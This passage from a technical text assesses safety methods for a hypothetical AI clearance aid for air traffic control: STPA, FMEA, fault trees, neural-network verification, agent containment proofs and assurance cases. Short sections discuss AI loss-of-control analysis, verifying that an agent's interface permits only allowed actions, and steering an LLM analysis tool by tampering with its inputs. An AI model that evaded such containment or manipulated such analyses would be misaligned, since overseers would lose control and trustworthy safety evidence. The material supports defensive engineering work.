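The list omits "the aid makes an unsafe proposal" because that is a possible cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn against mixing causes with hazards, since an analyst who starts from particular causes easily overlooks others. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint, such as "aircraft must keep the required separation". A further constraint requires that, if separation is lost, someone detects the loss and acts before the aircraft collide.

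In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what information comes back. The controller sends clearances to pilots, and the pilots steer the aircraft. The controller learns what happened from radar and the pilots' replies. The aid receives the same radar data and sends proposals to the controller, who can reject them or switch the aid off. The diagram also records the information about the traffic that each controller, human or machine, needs, because a command based on wrong information can be unsafe.

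Just drawing the diagram can expose a flaw. Suppose the controller rejects a proposal and gives the pilot a different clearance by radio. If no arrow leads from the radio to the aid, the aid will base its next proposals on the old clearance. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis, reports that analysts easily identify this kind of missing feedback because they check whether every control loop is closed.

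The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways, and the analyst checks every command in the diagram for all four. The table shows this check for two of the commands.

| | The aid proposes a clearance | The controller accepts a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Given when unsafe | It proposes a descent through the level of another aircraft 3 nautical miles away | The clearance would bring two aircraft too close |
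| Not given when needed | It proposes nothing while two aircraft converge and the controller is relying on it to spot conflicts | The controller overlooks a proposal that would have resolved a conflict |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | It proposes a turn too late for the aircraft to complete it in time | The proposal was safe a minute ago but no longer is |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It leaves a proposal on the screen after the traffic has changed | Does not apply, because accepting takes only an instant |

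Every entry needs a context because a descent is unsafe only in some situations. If it were always unsafe, designers would not have let the aid propose one.

In the fourth step, the analyst works out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about. Some scenarios involve no unsafe command at all. For example, the controller may accept a perfectly good clearance, and the pilot of another aircraft with a similar call sign may follow it. Each scenario then yields a requirement:

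| Unsafe control action | How it could come about | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The aid proposes a descent into another aircraft's path | The controller changed the other aircraft's clearance by radio, and the aid still has the old one | The aid must make no proposals near an aircraft whose radar track departs from its recorded clearance |
| The aid proposes a turn too late | The developers assumed that every pilot starts to turn within 15 seconds | A proposed turn must still work if the pilot takes 40 seconds |
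| The aid leaves an outdated proposal on the screen | It calculates each proposal once and never checks it again | The aid must recheck open proposals at every radar update and withdraw any that have become unsafe |
| The controller accepts an unsafe proposal | The display highlights only the aircraft that would move | The display must show every aircraft that the clearance would bring within 10 nautical miles |
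| The controller fails to resolve a conflict | The aid stops working while the sector is very busy | The sector must never hold more aircraft than the controller can keep apart without the aid |

The last requirement has nothing to do with the software, and if the operator is buying the aid to put more aircraft through each sector, it removes much of the reason to buy it. It also concerns a moment when people are prone to err, because a sudden failure of the aid in heavy traffic would be both a handover and an emergency. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covered 100 studies of autonomous ships and found that unsafe control actions by human operators were concentrated in those two situations.

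### Methods that start from failing parts

Two older methods are still more common in industry. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the parts of a system, asks how each could fail and traces the effects up through the system. The aid's radar link, for instance, could deliver no data, late data or wrong data. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) rates each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, then multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 125. This number has the same weakness as the combined trustworthiness scores. If detectability is equal, a catastrophic failure that almost never happens (5 × 1) gets the same number as a harmless one that happens all the time (1 × 5).

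A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts from one unwanted event and breaks it into combinations of simpler events, joined by "and" or "or", until reaching events that need no further explanation. The safety target for the clearance aid contains a small fault tree. An unsafe clearance reaches a pilot if the aid proposes it *and* the controller misses it, so the analyst multiplies *u* by *m*.

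A shared cause can make such a calculation wrong. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 unsafe proposals in a million arise because the radar shows an aircraft in the wrong place. The controller sees the same wrong picture and accepts all 10. The rate of accepted unsafe proposals is then ten times the target, even if the controller catches the other 990. An analyst can give the radar error its own branch in the tree, but only if they think of it.

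Leveson and Thomas object more generally that putting a probability on a failure assumes it occurs at random with a stable frequency. Metal fatigue roughly fits this assumption, but they argue that software and people do not. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced false signals as they unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. The software treated them as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, although no part had broken. Failure probabilities can also be badly wrong for hardware. The maker of an aircraft battery had calculated that cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

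Learned components make the difficulty worse. A neural network does not wear out, and if it makes a bad proposal in one traffic situation, it will normally make the same one whenever that situation recurs. An FMEA of the aid could contain the row "network: wrong output", but the analyst would have little to write under "cause", because no identifiable part of the network is responsible. The frequency of wrong outputs depends on the traffic, so a rate measured over Scotland may not hold over London. Sulaman and colleagues describe a version of FMEA for software that counts incorrect behaviour as a failure, but the analyst must still know in what ways the behaviour could be incorrect.

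STPA doesn't assume that something must break, but it doesn't let the analyst see inside the network either. For nearly every unsafe proposal, the analyst could write that similar traffic was rare in the training data, which may well be true but doesn't identify which traffic to worry about. The method is more useful for analyzing the system around the network. Four of the five requirements in the table above would make just as much sense if the aid ran on hand-written rules, and the fifth, about slow pilots, would need only a different kind of fix.

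### What a hazard list establishes

An entry on the list shows that the design allows a particular route to harm. For example, if the documents contain no link from the radio to the aid, analysts can be sure before any incident that the aid can work from an outdated clearance. But the list cannot show that it includes every route to harm.

Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe control action are "provably complete". This is plausible for the types, because a command is either given or not, and a given command can only be wrong in itself or in its timing or duration. But the analyst also has to think of the contexts in which a command would be unsafe, and there is no complete list of those. For example, an analyst who has never heard of two aircraft having similar call signs will miss that problem even after considering all four types.

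The fourth step is even less structured. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a formal structure for it, both to help beginners who get stuck and to give reviewers a way to find gaps. The diagram also has limits. It shows commands and information, but Leveson and Thomas note that it does not normally capture physical closeness or the spread of fire. An analyst would need another method to notice that the aid and its backup computer are in the same room.

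The list does not contain frequencies. STPA is a worst-case method, so an unsafe control action stays on the list even if a safeguard would nearly always stop it. An unsafe proposal from the aid therefore gets the same entry whether controllers miss one in 1,000 or one in 10. This is sensible when designing the aid, which should not rely on controllers to catch its unsafe proposals. But even a complete and faultless STPA would not give the assessor a value for *u* or *m*.

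### How far methods and teams agree

According to Leveson and Thomas, in every comparison so far STPA has found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They give no figures and refer readers to presentations at MIT's workshops on the method. Other researchers have had more mixed results.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. The students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to the software of three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and a collision warning device for pilots. They identified more distinct safety requirements with STPA but needed more time, which contradicts the claim about cost, at least for beginners. They found the three methods about equally easy to use. The experiment counted requirements without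 testing whether they would prevent accidents, so a method could score well by producing many minor requirements while missing vital ones.

Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA qualitatively on one system, a car's collision-avoidance system, and concluded that the two gave similar results. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, in which the analyst asks what would happen if each function of the system went wrong. On balance, STPA probably finds some problems that the older methods miss, particularly in software. The number is uncertain, and none of these studies had a complete list of hazards to compare the results with.

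The best evidence on whether different teams find the same hazards in the same system comes from a European project that ran from 1998 to 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the project. Seven teams from different organisations analysed one ammonia storage plant. They received the same documents, visited the site together and shared the answers to their questions, but each team chose its own methods.

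All seven teams identified the most important hazardous events, but the scenarios they selected differed substantially in detail. In some cases, they agreed only on the wording. When they assessed a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that all the ammonia escaped into the air at once, others that the inner tank broke but the outer concrete wall held the ammonia, and one that part of the roof gave way. Two analysts of the clearance aid could likewise both write "unsafe proposal" and mean different events.

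The teams agreed far less about frequencies. Six of them estimated how often each of a common set of accidents would happen, while the seventh only counted the barriers that would have to fail. For the rupture of one 10-inch pipe, the highest estimate was 20,000 times the lowest. Much of this came from different assumptions about such things as the length of the pipe and how many hours a year it was in use. The project then fixed these assumptions and asked for new estimates:

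| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, first round | With common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of the 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of the refrigerated tank | 100 | 50 |
| Truck breaks away from its loading arm, or the arm ruptures | 25,000 | 14,000 |

With common assumptions, the estimates for seven of the 11 accidents were within a factor of 100 of each other. The loading arm remained the extreme case because one team had split the accident into four causes, including a truck moving by accident and a badly connected flange. Data existed for only one of these, so the team guessed the rest, and its guesses made up most of its total estimate. An analyst estimating how often a controller accepts a bad clearance from a new aid would be in much the same position.

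The six teams did largely agree on which accidents were the most and least likely. Relative judgements may therefore deserve more confidence than absolute ones. This is useful to a designer deciding what to fix first, but checking a target of one in a million requires an absolute judgement. Lauridsen and colleagues also mention an earlier exercise on system reliability, in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams. An assessor who sees only one team's estimate and margin will therefore tend to be too confident in it.

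Even the agreement on hazards should be interpreted cautiously. Lauridsen and colleagues warn that extending it to accident prevention would be misleading, because the methods differ greatly in how well they identify hazards and the measures against them. The project also did not analyse human and managerial factors in detail, and these matter a great deal for the clearance aid. Teams analysing a new AI aid would probably agree less, because they would lack the decades of experience that chemical engineers have with ammonia tanks.

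If two teams analyse the aid independently, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many unsafe control actions both have missed. Suppose one team finds 40 and the other finds 30, with 24 on both lists. The second team has found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all the unsafe control actions, the total is 30/0.6 = 50. Together the teams have found 46, so about four are missing. This assumes that the second team is no more likely to miss an unsafe control action because the first team missed it. Two teams with the same training and the same diagram will tend to overlook the same ones, so the true number will be higher.

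### STPA on AI systems and with AI's help

Analysts have begun to apply STPA to AI systems much more general than the clearance aid. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses it to study how people could lose control of highly capable AI models. One resulting constraint is that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. This constraint is simply an inverted hazard, and checking whether it is met would require a reliable measurement of what the model can do, which the analysis cannot provide.

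Other researchers use language models to do part of the analyst's work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) identifies the cost of STPA, not its value, as the main obstacle to wider use, which makes automating some of it attractive. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that language models were effective at working systematically through the checklist of unsafe control actions, a tedious job for a person.

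*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) reports results for a language model's analysis of an aircraft braking system. Of the 50 unsafe control actions the model listed, people judged 39 correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five wrong. For loss scenarios, the score was 49 out of 50. These results are good, but they don't measure what the model left out. The braking system is also the worked example in the *STPA Handbook*, so the model may have seen the answers in training.

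Omissions matter more here, because a reviewer can delete a wrong entry but may never notice a missing one. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) tested several models on extracting the material for an STPA from a document. The share of relevant items they found levelled off at around 92 percent, while additional extraction queries brought in more and more false ones. If a model had a 92 percent chance of finding each of 50 unsafe control actions, independently of the others, it would miss four on average and have about a 1.5 percent chance of finding them all. Human analysts may do no better, but this is hard to check because, as the same study notes, there is no structured collection of STPA results to compare them with.

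A tool that helps with safety analysis can itself create hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such a tool, treating the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call as controllers. It found several problems that an ordinary STPA would not raise, including that the tool could email a report with errors still unresolved and that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description. An assessor who receives a hazard list for the clearance aid should therefore ask how much of it a model wrote and who checked it against the design.

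### Improving a design or predicting accidents

Supporters of STPA can defend it much as others defend checklists, because it is meant to improve designs, not to predict accident rates. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting before the main design decisions and using the results to write requirements, choose between designs and plan tests. An incomplete list is still valuable for these purposes. The missing link between the radio and the aid is worth fixing whether it would have caused an accident every year or every thousand years. The battery calculation also suggests that a precise-looking number can do more harm than no number.

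This is a good defence of the method as a design tool. It would be stronger with evidence that teams who use STPA build safer systems, but the comparisons above only count or describe what the analysts found. This defence does not help someone decide whether the aid may go into service. The hazard list is normally a starting point for the safety case, the structured argument that supports this decision, but a team could meet every requirement on the list and still have an aid that makes one unsafe proposal in 100.

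## Proving properties of an AI system

A hazard analysis can list ways the clearance aid might make an unsafe proposal, but it cannot show that the aid will never make one. A mathematical proof can show this for every situation in a stated range, including those that no analyst or tester would think of. Computer scientists call this kind of proof formal verification.

### What goes into a proof

A proof about a system needs three inputs. The model of the system, *S*, describes mathematically what the system does. For a neural network this can be the network itself, because a trained network is a long formula whose numbers no longer change. The other two inputs are the environment model, *E*, and the specification, *φ*. The result has this form:

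If the world behaves as *E* allows, then *S* satisfies *φ*.

For the clearance aid, *E* might include the assumptions that the wind never exceeds 100 knots and that pilots start a turn within 15 seconds. *φ* might be the property that an aircraft following a proposed clearance keeps the required separation from every other aircraft for the next ten minutes.

The verifier is the program that searches for the proof. It may find one, find a counterexample (a specific situation where the specification fails), or run out of time without an answer.

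Many proofs about neural networks use a specification that needs hardly any environment model. It is called robustness, and it means that small changes to an input do not change the network's choice. Write *s*(*k*, *x*) for the score that the network gives option *k* on input *x*, and let *c* be the option with the highest score on a particular input *a*. The network is robust around *a*, within a distance *ε*, if

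*s*(*c*, *x*) > *s*(*k*, *x*)

for every other option *k* and every input *x* whose numbers each differ from those of *a* by at most *ε*. If the aid is robust around a traffic situation, radar errors up to *ε* cannot change its proposal there.

A robust proposal may still be wrong. For example, an aid can propose a descent into another aircraft's path and keep proposing it when the input changes slightly. A useful aid also cannot be robust for every input, because it has to propose different clearances in different traffic, and somewhere between two such situations a tiny change must alter its proposal. A robustness certificate therefore covers only inputs close to one chosen input.

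### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Many real networks consist largely of units that apply this function. Suppose the specification is that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

The quickest method computes an interval of possible values at each step of the network. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The second does too, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct, but it does not settle whether *y* can exceed 1.5.

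In fact *y* never exceeds 1. The first term can reach 1 only when *x*₂ is 0, and the second only when *x*₂ is 1, so they cannot both reach 1 at once. The interval method does not account for this because it bounds each term separately.

Splitting the problem into cases recovers what was lost. Each ReLU is either on, and passes its number through, or off, and gives 0:

| | Second ReLU on | Second ReLU off |
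|---|---|---|
| First ReLU on | *y* = 2*x*₁ − 1, at most 1 | *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, at most 1 |
| First ReLU off | *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, at most 1 | *y* = 0 |

The output is at most 1 in all four cases, which proves the specification. Splitting the input ranges also proves it. If *x*₁ is at most 0.5, the interval method gives *y* ≤ 1. If *x*₁ is at least 0.5, splitting the range of *x*₂ at 0.5 as well gives *y* ≤ 1.5 on both halves. This second proof takes three applications of the interval method.

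A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of something false. The interval method is sound because the true output always lies within its bounds. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question with a proof or a counterexample. The interval method alone is not complete, since it gave no answer about 1.5. Splitting by ReLUs is both sound and complete. If asked whether *y* stays below 0.9, it would find the counterexample *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0, where *y* is 1.

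Complete verification can take a very long time. Two ReLUs give four cases, but 300 could give 2³⁰⁰, a 91-digit number. Modern verifiers avoid most of these cases by computing bounds first and splitting into cases only where the bounds are too loose to give an answer.

### What verifiers have proved about real networks

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small neural networks that tell aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, takes five numbers that describe the encounter, and scores five possible advisories. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties that the networks should have. Checking four of these on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each gives 186 cases to prove or disprove. Some originally took days, and some runs never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner,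 Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three verifiers now settle all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per case.

The answer was "proved" for 139 questions and "refuted" for 47, so a quarter of the properties do not hold. Each refutation includes a specific encounter that an engineer can examine, which makes it about as useful as a proof.

VNN-COMP is an annual contest between verifiers. In the main part of the 2026 contest, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Vibecheck's two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

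The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five sets of questions. The last two rows come from the previous year's contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predictor of an aircraft component's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
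| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to whether a proof is feasible. The verifier settled every question about the largest network, VGG-16, but failed on more than a third of those about transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. But the questions were not equally hard. Some of the VGG-16 questions allowed only one pixel to change, while the transformer set excluded easy questions.

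How much of the input range a proof has to cover matters more. Most of the questions about images concern only inputs close to a single picture. Kaulen and colleagues describe one set of questions that covers every state of a controlled system within fixed limits, but those systems have only two to six inputs. In the simple description of traffic used earlier, a sector with 20 aircraft takes 96 numbers. Proving a property of the aid's network for all traffic in such a sector would go far beyond these results.

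Developers can also train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove. Ladner and colleagues give figures for recent networks of this kind that sort small photographs into ten classes. One of them labelled 84 percent of test images correctly. For 66 percent of test images, the label was correct and provably stayed the same when each colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. Training and testing a similar network with changes of up to 8 steps lowered these figures to 57 and 35 percent.

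### Proving things about the software around the model

Even VGG-16 is tiny compared with a current large language model. But a language model agent acts through ordinary software, which opens files and runs tools in response to the model's requests. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves properties of that software without assuming anything about the model. The model may output any request the interface can express, including harmful ones, and the proof must show that the software carries out only the actions the policy permits.

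They applied this to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents, and wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The verified interface has only four types of action. The policy lets the agent read files only in its own workspace and call only approved tools, and it limits the number of steps the agent can take. Dafny checked each path through the agent's workflow in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. A more capable model would not weaken the guarantee, because the proof covers every request any model could make through the interface.

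The guarantee covers only what crosses the interface. It can rule out an agent reading a forbidden file, but not an agent writing something false. It also assumes that the agent has no other way to affect the outside world. The interface must also be narrow. If the agent is allowed to run arbitrary programs, little can be proved, because those programs can do almost anything.

The clearance aid would have a narrow interface because it can only propose clearances. Engineers could prove that no clearance reaches a pilot until the controller has accepted it, whatever the network proposes. An assessor can establish this for the design by tracing the paths in the design documents, but that would not show whether the programmers followed the design. A proof about the code would largely settle that question.

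### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending this approach to AI in general, including systems more capable than people. They call a system guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is an environment model on a much larger scale, which must cover every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification and should err on the side of caution where possible. The guarantee can be absolute, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

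Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case with the weakness of testing. Evaluators tested ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. A test result also applies only to similar conditions. A driverless car that has completed a million safe miles may then meet drivers who have learned to behave more aggressively around such cars. They compare AI with bridge building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade, and credit a deeper theory of engineering with bringing the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

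The comparison with bridge engineering supports the case for proofs less than it seems to. Engineers can calculate whether a bridge will stand because they have measured how steel behaves under load, but there is no comparable theory of how an air traffic controller will respond to advice from a machine. Dalrymple and colleagues object that tests rely on strong assumptions about future conditions, but the world model used in a proof also contains such assumptions, and only observation can show whether those assumptions are true.

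A cautious world model reduces this problem. It does not have to predict when a pilot will turn if it allows for every delay up to some limit. But allowing for more possibilities leaves fewer actions that can be proved safe, and an assistant is useless if no action is permitted.

The specification is also difficult to write. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally. They suggest using several specifications at once or learning them, but a guarantee based on a learned specification is only as good as the learning. Air traffic control is easier because it already has numerical limits on separation between aircraft. The proposal looks most promising in fields like this, with well-tested physics and agreed limits, and least promising for a general-purpose assistant whose users may ask for anything.

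Defenders of the proposal can fairly reply that every other method also relies on assumptions about the world, and often leaves them unstated. A written world model at least lets critics dispute specific assumptions, which is an advantage but falls well short of a guarantee.

### How a valid proof can leave a system unsafe

The specification may be wrong. The requirements for the Mars Polar Lander did not mention the false signals from its legs, so engineers could have proved that the software met the requirements and still lost the spacecraft.

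Moon and Varshney ran into a less obvious version of this. They had language models write specifications and used three automatic checks to reject any that were too weak to mean anything. In one set-up, the specification contained a rule about every entry in a record that nothing ever wrote to. Because the record was empty, the rule was automatically true, so Dafny proved it and the specification passed all three checks. This happened when the language model could see the code it was writing a specification for; when it could not, it wrote a rule with real content. An assessor of the clearance aid would make the same mistake by proving that "the controller accepted every clearance in the log" when the aid never writes to the log.

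Some requirements are also hard to express. An assessor might want to know that the aid never becomes less cautious when another aircraft comes closer. That requires comparing the network's output in two situations, and the contest's standard specification language could not directly describe such a comparison until a new version came out in 2026.

The environment model may be wrong even if everything else is right. Kaulen and colleagues describe 80 properties concerning the stability of a neural network that controls a small drone. To keep the mathematics manageable, the designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a second neural network trained to imitate them. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the properties and refuted 12. This is a good test of a verifier, but the 68 proofs apply to the drone as the second network models it. Before relying on them for a real drone, someone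 would have to show how far that model can deviate from the drone's actual motion.

The system that runs may differ from the one in the proof. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the order of operations can change the result. With about seven significant digits, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order and so get different results. In the 2025 contest, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a specification on one machine and satisfied it on another.

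A rounding error of a millionth of a mile does not matter when the requirement is 5 miles. But rounding can matter when two proposals have almost the same score, because it may determine whether the aid proposes a left or right turn. The makers can deal with this by proving that both turns are safe, or that the scores always differ by more than the rounding error.

A proof may also cover only part of the system. One set of questions in the contest concerns a filter for chatbots that recognises, for example, requests for medical advice. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies them. The verifiers check only the small network, within ranges that the designers built from rewordings of known sentences. If the numbers for a new wording fall outside these ranges, the proof does not apply, even if a person would see no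 difference in meaning.

Finally, the verifier may be faulty. The 2025 contest included 50 questions with a hidden counterexample. One verifier wrongly reported a proof for 12 of them, and another did so for 18. On a different set of 200 questions, one verifier reported 190 proofs and another reported 29 counterexamples, so they contradicted each other on at least 19 questions. Both verifiers kept all their points when the organisers scored the results with no allowance for rounding, but the organisers counted 19 of the proofs as wrong when they allowed for an error of one millionth.

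Under rules the organisers introduced in 2026, a counterexample counts against another verifier's proof only if it violates the original specification exactly, in one fixed software environment. In the main part of that year's contest, they recorded one wrong or incomplete answer for α,β-CROWN, none for Vibecheck and 94 for the verifier in fourth place. Some of these were missing counterexamples rather than false proofs. However, the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another verifier finds a counterexample.

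If a verifier writes out its proof, a much simpler program can check every step. Developers of SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula can be true, already use this approach. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) entered a version of its solver in a competition that checks proofs as it runs. This version did markedly worse than the institute's other entries, perhaps partly because it also used different underlying solvers, but it gives extremely high confidence in its answers. The organisers of VNN-COMP hope to require such proofs eventually.

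Rounding errors and faulty verifiers have technical remedies, and an assessor can already reduce the risk by using two unrelated verifiers. Better tools will not correct a wrong specification or environment model; that takes people who know how traffic, pilots and controllers behave.

### Whether some safe behaviour is unprovable

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) argues that verification has a limit that no amount of computing power could remove. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits, *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, because no program that prints them can be much shorter than the list itself.

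Hasan writes a single decision by an AI system as a string *x*, which contains the input, the output and the policy. *P*(*x*) is the claim that the output complies with the policy. The theorem is about any fixed system of proof that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list one after another. For all sufficiently large *n*, such a system cannot prove any statement of the form

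*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*

To see why, suppose the system proved such a statement for *n* = 1,000,000. Someone could then write a program that goes through all proofs in order, stops at the first one that proves a statement of this form for this *n*, and prints the string *x* from it. If the fixed part of the program takes 10,000 bits and writing down the number one million takes about 20 more, the whole program takes roughly 10,020 bits. It prints *x*, although the system has proved that this takes more than a million bits. This is impossible because the system proves only true statements.

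The theorem is sound and closely follows a result Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, but it does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a certain complexity. The theorem rules out proving *P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n* together. The obstacle is the complexity claim, *K*(*x*) > *n*, which a verifier does not need to prove to certify a decision. For example, a controller can check that two aircraft are 5 miles apart without knowing the Kolmogorov complexity of the traffic.

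A contrived policy, under which a decision complies whenever *x* has an even number of bits, illustrates the gap. Compliant strings can then be arbitrarily complex, and there are enough of them to meet the theorem's assumptions, but anyone can prove that each one complies by counting its bits. Compliance is likewise provable under any policy that a computer can always decide, because a record of the computation serves as the proof.

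Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance. The theorem does not support this either, because if a compliant decision had no proof in the system, nobody could attach one. The recommendation is still sensible, because checking one clearance in one traffic situation is far easier than verifying a network for every situation.

No program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. But a network with a fixed number of ReLUs has a finite number of cases to check, so a complete verifier could in principle settle any question like those about ACAS Xu. The practical obstacle is the time it would take.

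### A proof about the clearance aid

A proof that covers the aid's network in all traffic looks out of reach, but its makers could put a small program between the network and the controller's screen. For each proposal, this filter would calculate where the aircraft could go under the environment model, and withhold the proposal if any other aircraft might come too close. In a sector with 20 aircraft, each proposal would require 19 comparisons. Because the filter is short, ordinary code, engineers could plausibly prove that it never passes a clearance that leads to a loss of separation within the model, whatever the network proposes. They could then retrain the network without redoing the proof.

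The filter's usefulness depends on what the environment model allows for. At 450 knots, an aircraft covers 1.9 nautical miles in 15 seconds and 5 in 40 seconds. A filter that allows pilots 40 seconds to start a turn must therefore account for an aircraft being anywhere along 5 nautical miles of its old course, a distance equal to the required separation. It would accommodate slower pilots, but it would also withhold many clearances that controllers would consider safe. In a crowded sector, it might leave them with no proposals.

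Suppose the makers settle on a compromise and the filter stops 950 of the 1,000 unsafe proposals in every million. The other 50 get through because a pilot, the wind or the radar behaved in a way that the model excludes. Controllers could then miss one unsafe proposal in 50, instead of one in 1,000, and still meet the target. But the figure of 950 depends on how often the real world stays within the model, which the proof does not establish, so the makers would need records of actual flights to estimate it.

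The remaining 50 may also be harder to catch than the average unsafe proposal, because a radar error, for instance, gives both the filter and the controller wrong data.

Engineers could also prove, for example, that the software withdraws outdated proposals at the next radar update and that a rejected clearance never reaches a pilot. The controller's miss rate would remain an assumption. The filter might raise that rate, because controllers who know a verified program has checked every proposal may look at each one less carefully.

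## Arguing that a system is safe: assurance cases and their review

The makers of the clearance aid now have a hazard list and some proofs about their software, but nobody has measured the aid's miss rate. Someone has to decide whether this is enough to show that the system is safe. An assurance case sets out the reasoning for that decision. It contains a claim about a system in a particular use, the evidence, and an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

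Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, trace safety cases to a British committee of the 1970s. The committee found that rules prescribing particular precautions led people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. A safety case instead requires the operator to identify its own risks, choose its own precautions and explain why they are enough. The British oil and gas, rail and defence sectors now use safety cases, and so do some makers of cars and medical devices.

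### A short case for the clearance aid

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three main parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to a larger claim, and the warrant is the reason for accepting that rule. Engineers usually draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the leaves.

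The following invented assurance case covers the aid, including the filter that withholds unsafe proposals. Its main claim is that controllers using the aid in the traffic it was designed for will accept at most one unsafe clearance per million proposals.

| Leaf | Claim | Support | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No clearance reaches a pilot until the controller accepts it | Proof about the aid's code | Proof |
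| 2 | The filter withholds every proposal that is unsafe within the environment model | Proof about the filter's code | Proof |
| 3 | At most 50 proposals per million are unsafe because a pilot, the wind or the radar behaves in a way the model excludes | Replay of recorded flights through the aid | Test |
| 4 | Controllers accept at most one in 50 of the unsafe proposals that pass the filter | None yet | Assumption |
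| 5 | Supervisors switch the aid off outside its operating conditions | Operating manual | Document |

The argument is mostly arithmetic. If there are 50 unsafe proposals per million and controllers accept one in 50 of them, then controllers accept one unsafe proposal per million. The warrant is that the acceptance rate in leaf 4 applies to the proposals counted in leaf 3. It would fail if the rate came from a trial with ordinary unsafe proposals, since those that get past the filter may be harder to catch.

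The argument also requires that the aid cannot cause harm in any other way, a condition that is not among the leaves. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) calls such a supporting statement a side claim. This side claim depends on the hazard list being complete, which nobody can show.

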